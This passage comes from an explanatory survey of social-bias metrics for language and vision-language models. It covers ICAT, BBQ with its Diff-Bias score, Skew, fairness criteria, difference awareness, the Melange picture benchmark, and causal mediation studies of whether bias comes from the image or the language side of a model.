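A perfect model has an ICAT score of 100, a fully biased one 0, and a random one 50. Because the score combines lms and ss, it does not show which of them changed. A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 72, as does an unbiased but less capable model with an lms of 72 and an ss of 50. Changing the first model's ss from 60 to 40 also gives 72, so ICAT would not register a bias that reversed direction. Published ICAT scores are not all comparable. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) calculates lms and ss from a model's choices among all three options. A model choosing at random then picks a meaningful option two-thirds of the time, so it would score 67 on the original scale instead of 50.

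### Answers to questions

BBQ comes closer to ordinary use because it records a model's answers. Its 58,492 examples come from templates in which Parrish and colleagues first leave out the information needed to answer the question and then add it. The added information disambiguates the question, so "unknown" is no longer correct. The facts agree with the stereotype in half of the disambiguated questions and contradict it in the other half.

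Accuracy is the share of correct answers, calculated separately for ambiguous and disambiguated questions. The usual bias score is Diff-Bias, from Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *KoBBQ*, a Korean version of the test. For ambiguous questions,

Diff-Bias = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers.

For disambiguated questions,

Diff-Bias = accuracy where the facts fit the stereotype − accuracy where they contradict it.

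For example, a model might answer 48 of 50 questions correctly when the woman was the secretary, but only 40 of 50 when the man was. Its accuracy is then 88 per cent and its Diff-Bias is 96 − 80 = 16 percentage points. A score of zero means no bias in either direction, and a negative score means a bias against the stereotype.

Parrish and colleagues originally used a different score. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) and *PakBBQ* (2025), a version of BBQ for Pakistan, give it as 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1, with the result multiplied by (1 − accuracy) for ambiguous questions. If every count comes from the ambiguous questions, the ambiguous score simplifies to Diff-Bias. But *JBBQ* (2024), the Japanese version, warns that the original method uses the score for one kind of question to calculate the score for the other, which can mislead when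 a model behaves differently on the two.

Both scores depend on someone deciding which answer is stereotyped. The American test treats drug use as a stereotype about poor people, but Jin and colleagues treat it as a stereotype about rich people in Korea, so the same answer would count as stereotyped in one country and anti-stereotyped in the other. They asked 100 South Koreans about each stereotype and dropped the stereotypes that too few people recognised.

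### Shares and error rates

An image search returns a ranked list, so its bias lies in who appears near the top. Skew compares a group's share of the first k results with its desired share:

Skew = ln (share among the first k results / desired share).

If 8 of the first 10 results for "secretary" show women and the desired share is half, Skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for women and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for men. Testers often report only the largest value across groups, here 0.47. With a desired share of 90 per cent, Skew for women would be −0.12, so the choice of standard can reverse the conclusion here too. Skew does not depend on the order of the first k results, so it is the same whether the two men appear first and second or ninth and tenth. It also does not measure relevance, so a search engine that returned equal numbers of random women and men would have zero Skew when the desired share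 is half.

For decisions and classifications, demographic parity requires a model to give the positive answer equally often to each group:

P(answer "yes" | group 1) = P(answer "yes" | group 2).

Equalized odds requires this only among cases with the same true answer, so that each group has the same rate of correct detections and the same rate of false alarms:

P(answer "yes" | truth, group 1) = P(answer "yes" | truth, group 2).

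Equalized odds and demographic parity conflict whenever the true rates differ between groups and the model is accurate. For example, suppose a model has to decide whether each of 200 photographs shows a doctor, and 60 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are doctors. A model that is always right labels 60 men and 30 women as doctors, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points. A model that labels 40 people of each gender as doctors satisfies demographic parity, but it must miss at least 20 male doctors and mislabel at least 10 women who are not doctors.

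Demographic parity therefore ignores the true labels, while equalized odds relies on those labels being fair. If whoever labelled the photographs had marked female doctors as nurses, a model that copied this error would still satisfy equalized odds. Equalized odds also does not apply to generated pictures that have no true answer to compare with. For image-text models, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both demographic parity gaps and differences in misclassification to compare ways of removing bias.

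### Which of two models is fairer?

Suppose that two models each answer 100 ambiguous questions.

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Accuracy | Diff-Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 0 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10 |

Model A has a perfect Diff-Bias score, but it makes baseless claims about people in 60 of 100 cases. Thirty of those claims fit a stereotype, compared with 10 for model B. Someone in the stereotyped group would have good reason to prefer model B.

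A could also be considered less biased than B, because social bias is a systematic difference and A's guesses don't lean either way overall. All ten of B's guesses follow the stereotype, which would happen less than once in 1,000 tests if each guess were equally likely to go either way. B therefore has a real association, though it usually doesn't affect B's answers. With a longer or more confusing prompt, it might affect many more of them.

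The models differ in how often they guess and which way their guesses lean. A single score must either omit one of these or set how much each counts. Diff-Bias does not register guesses that cancel each other out. Accuracy does not reflect direction, so B's would still be 90 per cent if its ten guesses had been split evenly. The two scores are also linked, because Diff-Bias on ambiguous questions can never exceed 100 minus accuracy. B's score of 10 is therefore the highest possible for a model with 90 per cent accuracy, even though it looks small. For most uses B is probably the better model, since it stereotypes people a third as often. That judgement depends on the three counts in the table, and Diff-Bias alone would favour the other model.

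### When abstention looks like fairness

A model that answers "unknown" to everything scores perfectly on ambiguous questions. On disambiguated questions, its accuracy falls to 0, but its Diff-Bias stays at 0 because it fails equally often whether the facts fit the stereotype or contradict it. More generally, Zhang and colleagues state in their study of retrieval that when accuracy on disambiguated questions is below 50 per cent, Diff-Bias cannot exceed twice the accuracy, so a model with very low accuracy cannot have a high Diff-Bias.

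Selective abstention is harder to notice. Suppose a model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions in which the facts fit the stereotype, but only 25 of 50 in which they contradict it, and answers "unknown" to the other 25. It never wrongly names a woman as the secretary, but it needs more evidence to name a man. Its Diff-Bias is 40 points, the same as if it had named the wrong person 25 times. Naming the wrong person is a more serious error, so testers need to count wrong names and unnecessary "unknown" answers separately.

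Manduru and Domeniconi use the term vacuous neutrality for low bias scores that come from guessing, blanket abstention or a habit such as always choosing option A. They tested nine small language models, with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters, and found bias scores mostly within 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. Yet one version of Meta's Llama had F1 scores, which account for both missed and false answers, below 9 per cent on ambiguous questions about age and nationality and above 80 per cent once the context gave the answer. Its answers hardly ever indicated that evidence was missing, so it would give users many unfounded claims about people, which its bias score would not reveal.

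Some tests do not let the model abstain. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows a vision-language model two people doing something and asks, for example, which of them is better at it. The model must choose one of the two. An uneven split across many image pairs reveals an association, but the test cannot distinguish a model that would confidently pick one person from a model that would decline to answer if it could.

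### Why averages hide a shift and measures disagree

An average bias score can hide changes in individual categories, because a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, compared RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two modified versions that incorporate facts from Wikidata. The average CrowS-Pairs scores were similar, at 58.7 for RoBERTa, 58.2 for KEPLER and 58.5 for CoLAKE. But CoLAKE scored lower than RoBERTa on gender (54.4 compared with 60.2) and higher on socioeconomic status (66.7 compared with 62.0).

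This average has two further problems. It gives every category equal weight, so the 60 pairs on disability count as much as the 516 on race. It also lets scores on opposite sides of 50 offset each other. CoLAKE's score of 44.0 on nationality, which leans against the stereotype, brings its average closer to the ideal of 50. The average distance from 50 is 9.3 for RoBERTa, 8.7 for KEPLER and 9.8 for CoLAKE. By this measure CoLAKE is slightly worse than RoBERTa, although its average score is slightly better.

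The three tests that Kraft and Soulier used also disagree about which model is least biased.

| Measure | Ideal | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, average effect size | 0 | 0.458 | 0.684 | 0.334 |
| CrowS-Pairs, average | 50 | 58.65 | 58.17 | 58.50 |
| StereoSet, ICAT | 100 | 67.11 | 65.50 | 66.45 |

Each model has the best score on one measure. The differences on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are small enough to be mostly noise, but the results for religion conflict sharply. On SEAT, KEPLER's religious bias is seven times RoBERTa's (0.890 against 0.127), but on CrowS-Pairs KEPLER scores an almost perfect 50.5 and RoBERTa scores 60.0. Sample size explains part of this conflict, since the ten-point gap on CrowS-Pairs comes from about 10 of 105 pairs. The tests also measure different things. SEAT compares sentences with hardly any context, while CrowS-Pairs uses full sentences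 about particular stereotypes, so a model's score could change on one and not the other.

Even the two halves of BBQ can show bias in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on questions about gender without any retrieved documents, and its Diff-Bias was 5.2 on ambiguous questions and −9.3 on disambiguated ones. The positive score means that the model leaned towards the stereotype when the question didn't contain enough evidence to answer it. The negative score means that, on questions with enough evidence, the model was more accurate when the evidence contradicted the stereotype.

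The wording of a test is another source of disagreement. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave BBQ to 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied only how the prompt listed the options and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. They ran each of the 22 resulting formats five times. For one open model, GLM 4.7 Flash, the bias score for age on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some other scores changed sign, and the models' ranking changed greatly between formats.

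Tang and colleagues report that prompt format accounts for most of the variance in scores, with a median share of 61 per cent on ambiguous questions. They calculated that share separately for each model and category, so it compares format only with random variation between repeated runs and does not show that format matters more than the choice of model. The 57-fold difference they report between formats is also less alarming than it sounds, because the smaller score was close to zero. The changes in ranking are better evidence that format matters, since people use these scores to choose between models. In tests of outside knowledge, added documents also change the format of the prompt, and a difference of a few points could come from that alone.

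### Errors in counting people

Scores for generated pictures need someone to decide who appears in each one. With thousands of pictures, testers usually leave this to a classifier, whose errors then enter the bias score. Let p be the true share of women, a the share of women whom the classifier labels as women, and b the share of men whom it labels as women. The measured share is

q = a × p + b × (1 − p).

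If a classifier labels 98 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men as women, it will measure an even split as 50 per cent women. But classifiers are often less accurate for some groups. DataComp's best filtered models mistook Black men for women 21 per cent of the time. If a classifier had that error rate and still recognised 98 per cent of women, an image generator that drew equal numbers of Black men and women would appear to draw 59.5 per cent women, and the tester would mistake the classifier's error for gender bias in the generator.

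A before-and-after comparison removes part of this error. If the true share of women rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the same classifier measures a rise from 28.7 to 44.1 per cent, so it detects the increase but measures it as about 15 points instead of 20. The comparison is reliable only if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Reference images can change the clothing, hairstyles and lighting in the generated pictures, and a classifier that relies on clothing could register a change in gender when only the uniforms have changed. Testers can correct for errors with p = (q − b) / (a − b), but they need to estimate a and b by hand-labelling a sample for each group, both with and without the added images. No correction can count people whom the categories leave out, such as non-binary people when the only labels are male and female.

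### Should a fair model treat groups the same?

Most of the measures above assume that fairness means equal treatment. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on this assumption. They argue that such benchmarks penalise models for recognising real and relevant differences. For instance, American law has applied compulsory military service only to men, and an employer that bans headwear at work may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They also cite Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Demographic factuality scores for images aim to detect this kind of error.

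Wang and colleagues built eight sets of questions, each with 1,000 cases that call for different treatment and 1,000 that call for equal treatment. Four sets are descriptive, which means that facts or laws determine the answer, and four are normative, which means that the answer depends on values. They score a model in two ways:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / all cases that call for one,

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where groups call for equal treatment).

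A model that draws 600 correct distinctions in the 1,000 cases where a difference exists and 200 unwarranted ones in the 1,000 where none does has a DiffAware of 0.60 and a CtxtAware of 0.75. Both scores are necessary because a model that always singled out the right group where a difference existed, and some group everywhere else, would have a DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 0.5.

The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and another test of equal treatment, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better CtxtAware but no better DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would change its answer to neither gender. BBQ would miss this kind of bias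 shift, since the instruction replaces a possible stereotype with a factual error about groups.

The case for equal treatment is still strong. Equal treatment protects people from arbitrary discrimination, and it doesn't require a developer to settle which differences matter. Anyone can check for it by changing the group in a question and seeing whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make group differences seem fixed and legitimate. When they prompted models to draw more distinctions, DiffAware rose but CtxtAware fell, so the models also drew more distinctions where they should not have. Drawing too many distinctions may do more damage than drawing too few, particularly when a model makes decisions about individuals.

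The normative questions are also open to dispute. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black or white Americans among management analysts, and the scoring counts "Black Americans" as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "no additional effort" and be marked wrong, although the disagreement is about politics rather than bias. Wang and colleagues accept that people may contest these values and advise against averaging the eight sets. Tang and colleagues found that the scores also depend heavily on prompt format, which accounted for a median of 90 per cent of the variance in DiffAware within a model and category, compared with 61 per cent for BBQ's ambiguous questions.

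Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had models decide whether a situation calls for equal or different treatment before answering. This gave the best DiffAware in 28 of 40 comparisons across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and the four normative question sets. The result supports their explanation, although the first step might increase DiffAware just by raising the possibility of different treatment. When the researchers supplied the correct decision for that step, the final answers still did not always improve, so a default to equal treatment cannot be the whole problem.

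The two positions conflict less than they appear to on factual questions. Equal treatment is a sound default when group membership is irrelevant, a condition that Tang and colleagues include in their definition of fairness. Group membership is relevant to who is subject to a military draft, but not to who was late for a meeting. Wang and colleagues suggest retrieval as a promising way to improve descriptive answers, where a model may lack the facts. Retrieved employment statistics can show that a group is underrepresented in an occupation, but facts alone cannot settle the normative question of what anyone should do about it.

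### Telling reduction from shift

To tell whether outside knowledge reduced bias or moved it elsewhere, a tester has to run the same questions with and without that knowledge and report at least the following.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Counts of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers to ambiguous questions | Guesses that cancel out, or a bias that reversed direction |
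| Accuracy on disambiguated questions, separately for facts that fit and contradict the stereotype, with wrong names and "unknown" counted apart | Blanket or selective abstention |
| All of these scores for each category and group, including those the knowledge does not concern | Bias that moved to another group |
| Changes question by question, such as correction and degradation rates | Opposite changes that leave the totals the same |
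| Questions on which groups really do differ | Factual errors caused by forced equality |
| Several prompt formats, and a run with irrelevant material of the same length | Effects of the longer prompt alone |

Tests of image generators also need the classifier's error rates, checked by hand for each group and condition. Image tests, too, should cover categories that the external knowledge does not address, because the same parts of a vector can encode several attributes. In one version of CLIP, Zhao and colleagues found that 37 of the 100 vector coordinates most useful for predicting gender were also among the 100 most useful for predicting race, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Changing those coordinates to reduce gender bias may therefore also change how the model represents race.

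Adding documents to a system can reduce bias on ambiguous questions while increasing it on disambiguated ones. Suppose a developer does this and tests the system on questions about gender. On 100 ambiguous questions, stereotyped answers fall from 35 to 12, anti-stereotyped ones fall from 15 to 8, and "unknown" rises from 50 to 80. Accuracy improves and Diff-Bias drops from 20 to 4 points. On disambiguated questions, correct answers fall from 46 to 44 out of 50 when the facts fit the stereotype, but from 42 to 27 out of 50 when they contradict it, so Diff-Bias rises from 8 to 34 points. If most of the new errors are "unknown", the system now guesses less often that the woman was the secretary, but it often answers "unknown" even when the minutes of the meeting show that the man was.

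## What changes when a model sees people instead of reading about them

BBQ questions identify people's groups in words, such as "man" and "woman" or "Christian" and "Jewish". A photograph has no such labels, so the model has to infer the group from faces, clothes and surroundings. A model that has learned to answer "unknown" when a question mentions Muslims may not do the same when a photograph shows someone in a headscarf.

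### The same questions in words and in pictures

In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) turned BBQ's ambiguous questions into pictures. They used seven categories (age, gender, appearance, socioeconomic status, race, religion and disability) and left out groups with no reliable visible sign, such as sexual orientations. They made ten pictures for each of 12,640 scenarios, or 126,400 in total.

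An image generator drew the setting and the two people separately. A vision-language model then removed unsuitable pictures, such as cartoons and those with hidden faces, and labelled the remaining people by apparent age, gender and race. The researchers paired people whose labels matched except on the attribute under test, so a rich person and a poor person had the same apparent age, gender and race. Human annotators also checked the pictures.

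Each model answered the questions in three settings:

- **Text only.** The model reads BBQ's original story, which identifies both people by group, and chooses one of them or "unknown".
- **Image only.** The model sees the picture and the question, and chooses the person on the left, the person on the right or "unknown".
- **Image with context.** The model also reads a neutral description of the scene that does not identify either person.

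The score, FaiR, is the share of answers that are "unknown". Every question is ambiguous, so FaiR is the same measure as accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions.

The study tested 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and all scored lower with pictures than with text. The average score fell by 0.291, from 0.79 to 0.50. This means the models guessed about people in 21 per cent of the text questions and in half of the picture questions. The table shows some of the results, including the smallest and largest drops.

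| Model | Text only | Image only | Image with context | Drop from text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.950 | 0.852 | 0.833 | 0.098 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 0.917 | 0.785 | 0.850 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.474 | 0.129 | 0.101 | 0.345 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.477 | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.956 | 0.542 | 0.564 | 0.414 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.909 | 0.384 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

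A good text score does not guarantee a good picture score. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the best text score of all 23 models but guessed on almost half of the picture questions. Model size does not reliably predict how much the score drops from text to pictures either. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, larger models had smaller drops, but the largest InternVL3.5 model had the biggest drop in the study.

Rezaei and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, may have less capacity for connecting vision and language. They base this on Qwen3.6, where the mixture-of-experts model lost three times as much as the ordinary one. But in the InternVL3.5 family, the mixture-of-experts model lost only a quarter as much as the ordinary 38-billion-parameter model, so this design cannot be the whole explanation.

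### Why poor eyesight does not explain the drop

The models might have guessed because they could not make out the people in the pictures. To check this, Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of the models which of two people had the attribute in question, for example "Which person looks wealthier?". The models chose correctly in 90 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. They scored 92 to 95 per cent on a second version that asked whether such a person was present.

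These narrow ranges cannot explain why the same seven models' FaiR scores ran from 0.08 to 0.90. LLaVA-OneVision-7B recognised the attributes about as well as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet it almost never answered "unknown" when the question was unanswerable. Counting only the pictures a model had shown it understood changed its FaiR score by about 0.01 at most.

### Which way the guesses lean

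FaiR does not show whether a guess follows a stereotype. That depends on the question's polarity, which is whether it is about something negative or positive. BBQ has two questions about the late arrivals at the board meeting, "Who was the secretary?" and "Who was the board chair?" The stereotyped answer is the woman for the first question and the man for the second. But for both questions, BBQ's label marks the group that the stereotype is about, which here is women.

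If a program counts every choice of the woman as stereotyped, a model that always follows the stereotype scores 100 per cent on the first question and 0 on the second. Its average is 50 per cent, the same as random guessing would produce. The uncorrected rate in the study was 49.6 per cent. It rose to 77 per cent after Rezaei and colleagues worked out the stereotyped answer separately for each polarity.

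That figure averages all three settings. When models guessed, they followed the stereotype 85 per cent of the time with text and 73 per cent of the time with pictures alone. Pictures therefore led to many more guesses, but a smaller share of them were stereotyped. Combining the averages gives a rough idea of the overall effect on 100 ambiguous questions:

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Diff-Bias |
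|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Image only | 50 | 36 | 14 | 22 |

Stereotyped answers double, while Diff-Bias rises by only half because many of the extra guesses cancel out. These numbers are approximate, partly because the stereotype labels cover only 27 per cent of the race scenarios and none of the socioeconomic ones.

### How much a neutral description restores

Adding the neutral description raised FaiR by 0.047 on average, about 16 per cent of the drop. Rezaei and colleagues report that the models that lost most from the switch to pictures also recovered most, but their results fit this only loosely. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, lost 0.474 and recovered 0.002. The nine InternVL models recovered 0.103 on average and the other 14 only 0.011, so the benefit depended mainly on the model family.

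Missing context is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The model never reads BBQ's story in the image-only setting, so it might guess, but most of the drop remained when the description supplied the scene. The answer options also changed, from "the man" and "the woman" to the people on the left and right. No setting used text with left and right as options, so the study cannot separate the effect of the picture from that of the wording. BBQ's text has also been public since 2021, and some models may have learned to recognise its style of question.

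### What synthetic pictures cannot show

Generated pictures can themselves contain stereotypes. The models identified people's religion correctly in 85 per cent of the *Melange* pictures. Religion is not directly visible, so the generator must have drawn signs of it, such as headwear, and these pictures test reactions to those signs as well as to religion. Rezaei and colleagues also did not control for facial expression or the colour of clothes. If the generator made poor people look sadder than rich people, a model might respond to the sadness. Since no picture contained the answer to the question asked about it, the benchmark cannot show whether a model would ignore clear visual evidence against a stereotype.

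*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced some of these problems by starting from 48 real photographs of people at work. An image editor produced ten versions of each photograph by changing the apparent race and gender of the face, keeping the clothes, pose and background the same as far as possible. The researchers then showed pairs of versions to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person appeared to earn more, seemed better educated or would be more comfortable to approach.

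The models still treated groups differently when only the faces differed. They tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. On income, they often rejected Black women and favoured white men. The edited faces are still synthetic, and the models could not answer "unknown", as in the test by Raj and colleagues. Results can also depend on who else is in the pair. In that test, models were more likely to identify Indian or Vietnamese people as struggling with an activity when the other person was Western.

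Two more comparisons found greater bias with pictures than with text. *Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's judgements of student profiles presented as text and as images. It measured how far the results were from equal treatment, on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. When the model chose between equally qualified students, the distance for race was 0.009 with text and 0.187 with images. Li and colleagues describe images as a back door past safeguards that a model learned from text. This fits the results, but the study did not test how the safeguards work. The measure also does not show which group was favoured, which matters because most models in the wider study favoured students from poorer backgrounds.

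In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models wrote stories for users whose gender was either stated in a sentence or shown in a picture. The gender bias score was 21.43 for a text-only Qwen model and 27.32 for a related vision-language model. Since these are two different models, the increase could come from the pictures or from the additional training on images.

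### Early evidence that language dominates

If pictures lead to more biased answers, the bias might come from the image encoder, the language model or the connection between them. How to reduce the bias depends on where it comes from, but studies have reached opposite conclusions about the source.

Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, examined ViLBERT and VisualBERT, two early models that process words and images together. In these models, the vector for "lawyer" depends partly on the picture that accompanies the word. Ross and colleagues extended WEAT, the test of associations between word vectors, to word-image pairs and collected 10,228 images for it.

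One experiment tested whether a picture can correct a stereotype. For men, it paired "lawyer" and "teacher" with pictures of male lawyers and teachers, and for women it used female ones. It then calculated

Σ s(x, A_x, B_x) − Σ s(y, A_y, B_y),

where x runs through the words for men and y through those for women, s is the WEAT association, and A_x and B_x are the two sets of occupation words with pictures of men. A_y and B_y are the same words with pictures of women. If the pictures overrode the stereotype, "woman" would be about as close to "lawyer" as "man" is, and the result would be near zero. But ViLBERT's effect size for gender and occupation was 1.77, compared with 1.80 when the researchers used pictures of both genders for every word. For VisualBERT it was 0.79, compared with 0.91.

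Another experiment compared pictures that fit a stereotype with pictures that contradict it. Ross and colleagues found few significant differences and concluded that most of the bias comes from language, but their results are more mixed than that. With pictures from Google Images, the effect sizes for gender and occupation ranged from −0.25 to 0.40. With pictures from ViLBERT's own training data, they ranged from 1.80 to 1.94, so changing the picture greatly changed that model's associations.

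### Causal mediation, step by step

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, reached the opposite conclusion with causal mediation analysis. This method changes an input and then measures how much of the effect passes through a particular part of the model. They studied GLIP, a model that receives a picture and a list of object names and marks the objects it finds. Their bias score is

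bias = Σ |FPR(object, men) − FPR(object, women)|,

where the sum runs over all object types and FPR, the false positive rate, is how often the model finds an object that is not there. For example, GLIP was more likely to imagine furniture and pets in pictures of women and vehicles in pictures of men.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Measure the bias with unchanged inputs. On MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the score was 1.434.
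2. Remove gender information from one input and measure again. Masking the people in the pictures lowered the score to 0.967, or by 33 per cent. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it to 1.212, or by 15 per cent.
3. Restore the original input, but give one part of the model the internal values it had when the gender information was missing. The resulting change is the indirect effect, which passes through that part.
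4. Do the reverse: remove the gender information from the input but keep that part at its original values. The resulting change is the direct effect, which takes other routes.

The indirect effect through the image encoder was about 53 per cent of the total effect of masking people. Weng and colleagues also found a larger effect from images than from text on a smaller dataset, where changing the images reduced bias by 13 per cent and changing the text reduced it by 6 per cent. Changing both at once reduced bias by more than either change alone but by less than the sum of the two reductions, so the effects partly overlapped.

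The percentages are less precise than they look. When the researchers randomly split pictures of men into two halves, the score was 0.278 on MS COCO and 0.341 on the smaller dataset, although gender could not have caused any difference. The second score is almost half the bias measured on that dataset, 0.763. Masking a person also removes more than gender, because it hides clothes, posture and anything the person is holding.

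### How both results can be right

Ross and colleagues measured the position of a word's vector, which depends heavily on the word. Weng and colleagues measured which objects a model finds in a picture, and their text was little more than a list of object names. They acknowledge that this probably lowered the contribution of language. The interventions also differed: one study swapped one picture of a person for another, while the other removed the person. Neither result therefore gives a general ranking of vision and language.

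*Freeze and Reveal* (Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues, 2025) compared two models by training either the image part or the text part of each on examples that contradict gender stereotypes, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. It then measured the gender gap, the difference in accuracy between matching pronouns to men and to women. In pictures of two people, CLIP's gap was 0.08 after training the image part and 0.17 after training the text part. The order was reversed for PaliGemma 2, a model that generates text, which had a gap of 0.18 after training the image part and 0.07 after training the text part.

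Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the more biased part is the image encoder in CLIP and the text side in PaliGemma 2. They suggest that size explains the difference, since PaliGemma 2 has five times as many parameters for text as for images. But the experiment shows which part is better at reducing the gender gap, not necessarily where the bias began, since a large language model might learn to compensate for an error from the image encoder. In pictures of one person, training PaliGemma 2's image part cut the gap from 0.33 to 0.03, but average accuracy also fell from 63 to 40 per cent, so the model became almost equally inaccurate for both genders.

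Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to locate the bias, in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*. They asked models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP whether a photograph showed, for example, a "female doctor", and then whether it showed a "male doctor". Next, they replaced the internal values of one layer at a time with those from the other question. The language layers generally had the largest effect on the answers. In InstructBLIP, however, the image layers had a larger effect than the language layers when the question did not mention an occupation.

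This study's design favours finding effects in language, because its two questions differ by one word while the picture stays the same. It also reports that image layers account for about a third of the effect in one LLaVA model. That is puzzling, because LLaVA's image encoder normally processes the picture without access to the question, so changing a word should not affect it. Weakening the layers with the largest effects did not reliably change bias the most, as the correlation between a layer's effect and the resulting change in bias was only 0.33.

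In the newer work, the balance between vision and language varies with the model and even with the wording of a question, so the conflict remains unsettled. Models can also go wrong in at least two ways. An association from text can override what the picture shows, as when a model calls a female guard a man. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes this error to strong language priors. The picture can also trigger a guess that the model would have avoided if it had read the same information, as in *Melange*. Giving the image more weight might correct the first error and worsen the second.

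### Direct questions and everyday tasks

The type of task also affects how much bias a test finds. For *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs, divided equally among combinations of gender, five racial groups and seven occupations. They first asked models direct multiple-choice questions about the pictured person's income, education, politics and religion. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each refused at least 98.8 per cent of the time. A test that counts refusals as unbiased would give these models almost perfect scores.

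All three models did describe the same photographs when asked. Huang and colleagues collected 16 descriptions per photograph and looked for words that were unusually common for one group. In some models' descriptions, "doctor" was typical for men and "nurse" for women. Each occupation had as many photographs of women as of men, so the jobs in the collection do not explain this difference. Models also mentioned race more often for Black or Asian people than for white people.

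Not every difference in wording is a bias. "Hijab" was common in descriptions of Middle Eastern women, probably because many of the photographs showed one. "Pasta" was typical of descriptions of white people, perhaps only because the cooks in those photographs were making it.

In another task, models completed a form with 20 entries about an imaginary person, such as religion, occupation and hobbies. Five entries already had random values. The researchers then measured how much one entry changed the others, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

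D = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / P(v | c)],

where P(v) is how often the model gives the value v overall, and P(v | c) is how often it does so when another entry has the value c. Suppose a model normally makes 60 per cent of people Christian, 20 per cent Buddhist and 20 per cent non-religious. If the form says "Asian", the shares change to 5, 90 and 5 per cent. Then D is about 1.5, which is above the researchers' threshold of 1.

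A strong association can be reasonable, such as the one between being a child and being a student. People therefore rated the 370 strongest associations for bias from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and the researchers counted averages of 3 or more as biased. One of these biased associations linked being an athlete with being Christian. All the models that completed the task also tended to link ethnic groups with particular religions, such as Asian people with Buddhism.

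Huang and colleagues conclude that bias is stronger in such everyday tasks than in direct questions. But the forms were images of text, so they show how a model reads and completes a document, not how it responds to a person's appearance. Bai and colleagues found a similar gap with text alone. The models in *VISBIAS* are also old. Their refusals depended on the question, and all of them answered when asked to compare the income or education of two people.

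### Why text may not correct a visual association

A system might retrieve a passage explaining that many secretaries are men and add it to the prompt. For a text-only question, the passage may weaken the association between the words "secretary" and "woman". When the question includes a picture, the association may instead start in the image encoder, prompted by visual features such as long hair or a blouse.

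The encoder usually does not read the prompt, so the passage can change how the language model uses the picture's vectors but not the vectors themselves. That might be enough if the language model makes the final connection between the woman in the picture and the job. The passage is less likely to help if the encoder's vectors already suggest "secretary", or if it is so long that it draws the model's attention away from the picture.

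*Melange* only hints at which is more likely. Its neutral description recovered little of the drop in FaiR, but it contained no facts about the groups and no reminder that the picture did not answer the question, so a more relevant text could do better. Testing this would require presenting the same people in words and in pictures, each with and without the retrieved passage. If the passage cut guesses from 20 to 8 per cent with text but only from 50 to 45 per cent with pictures, a text-only test would show a large improvement that users who upload photographs would hardly notice.

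## Bias in the knowledge sources themselves

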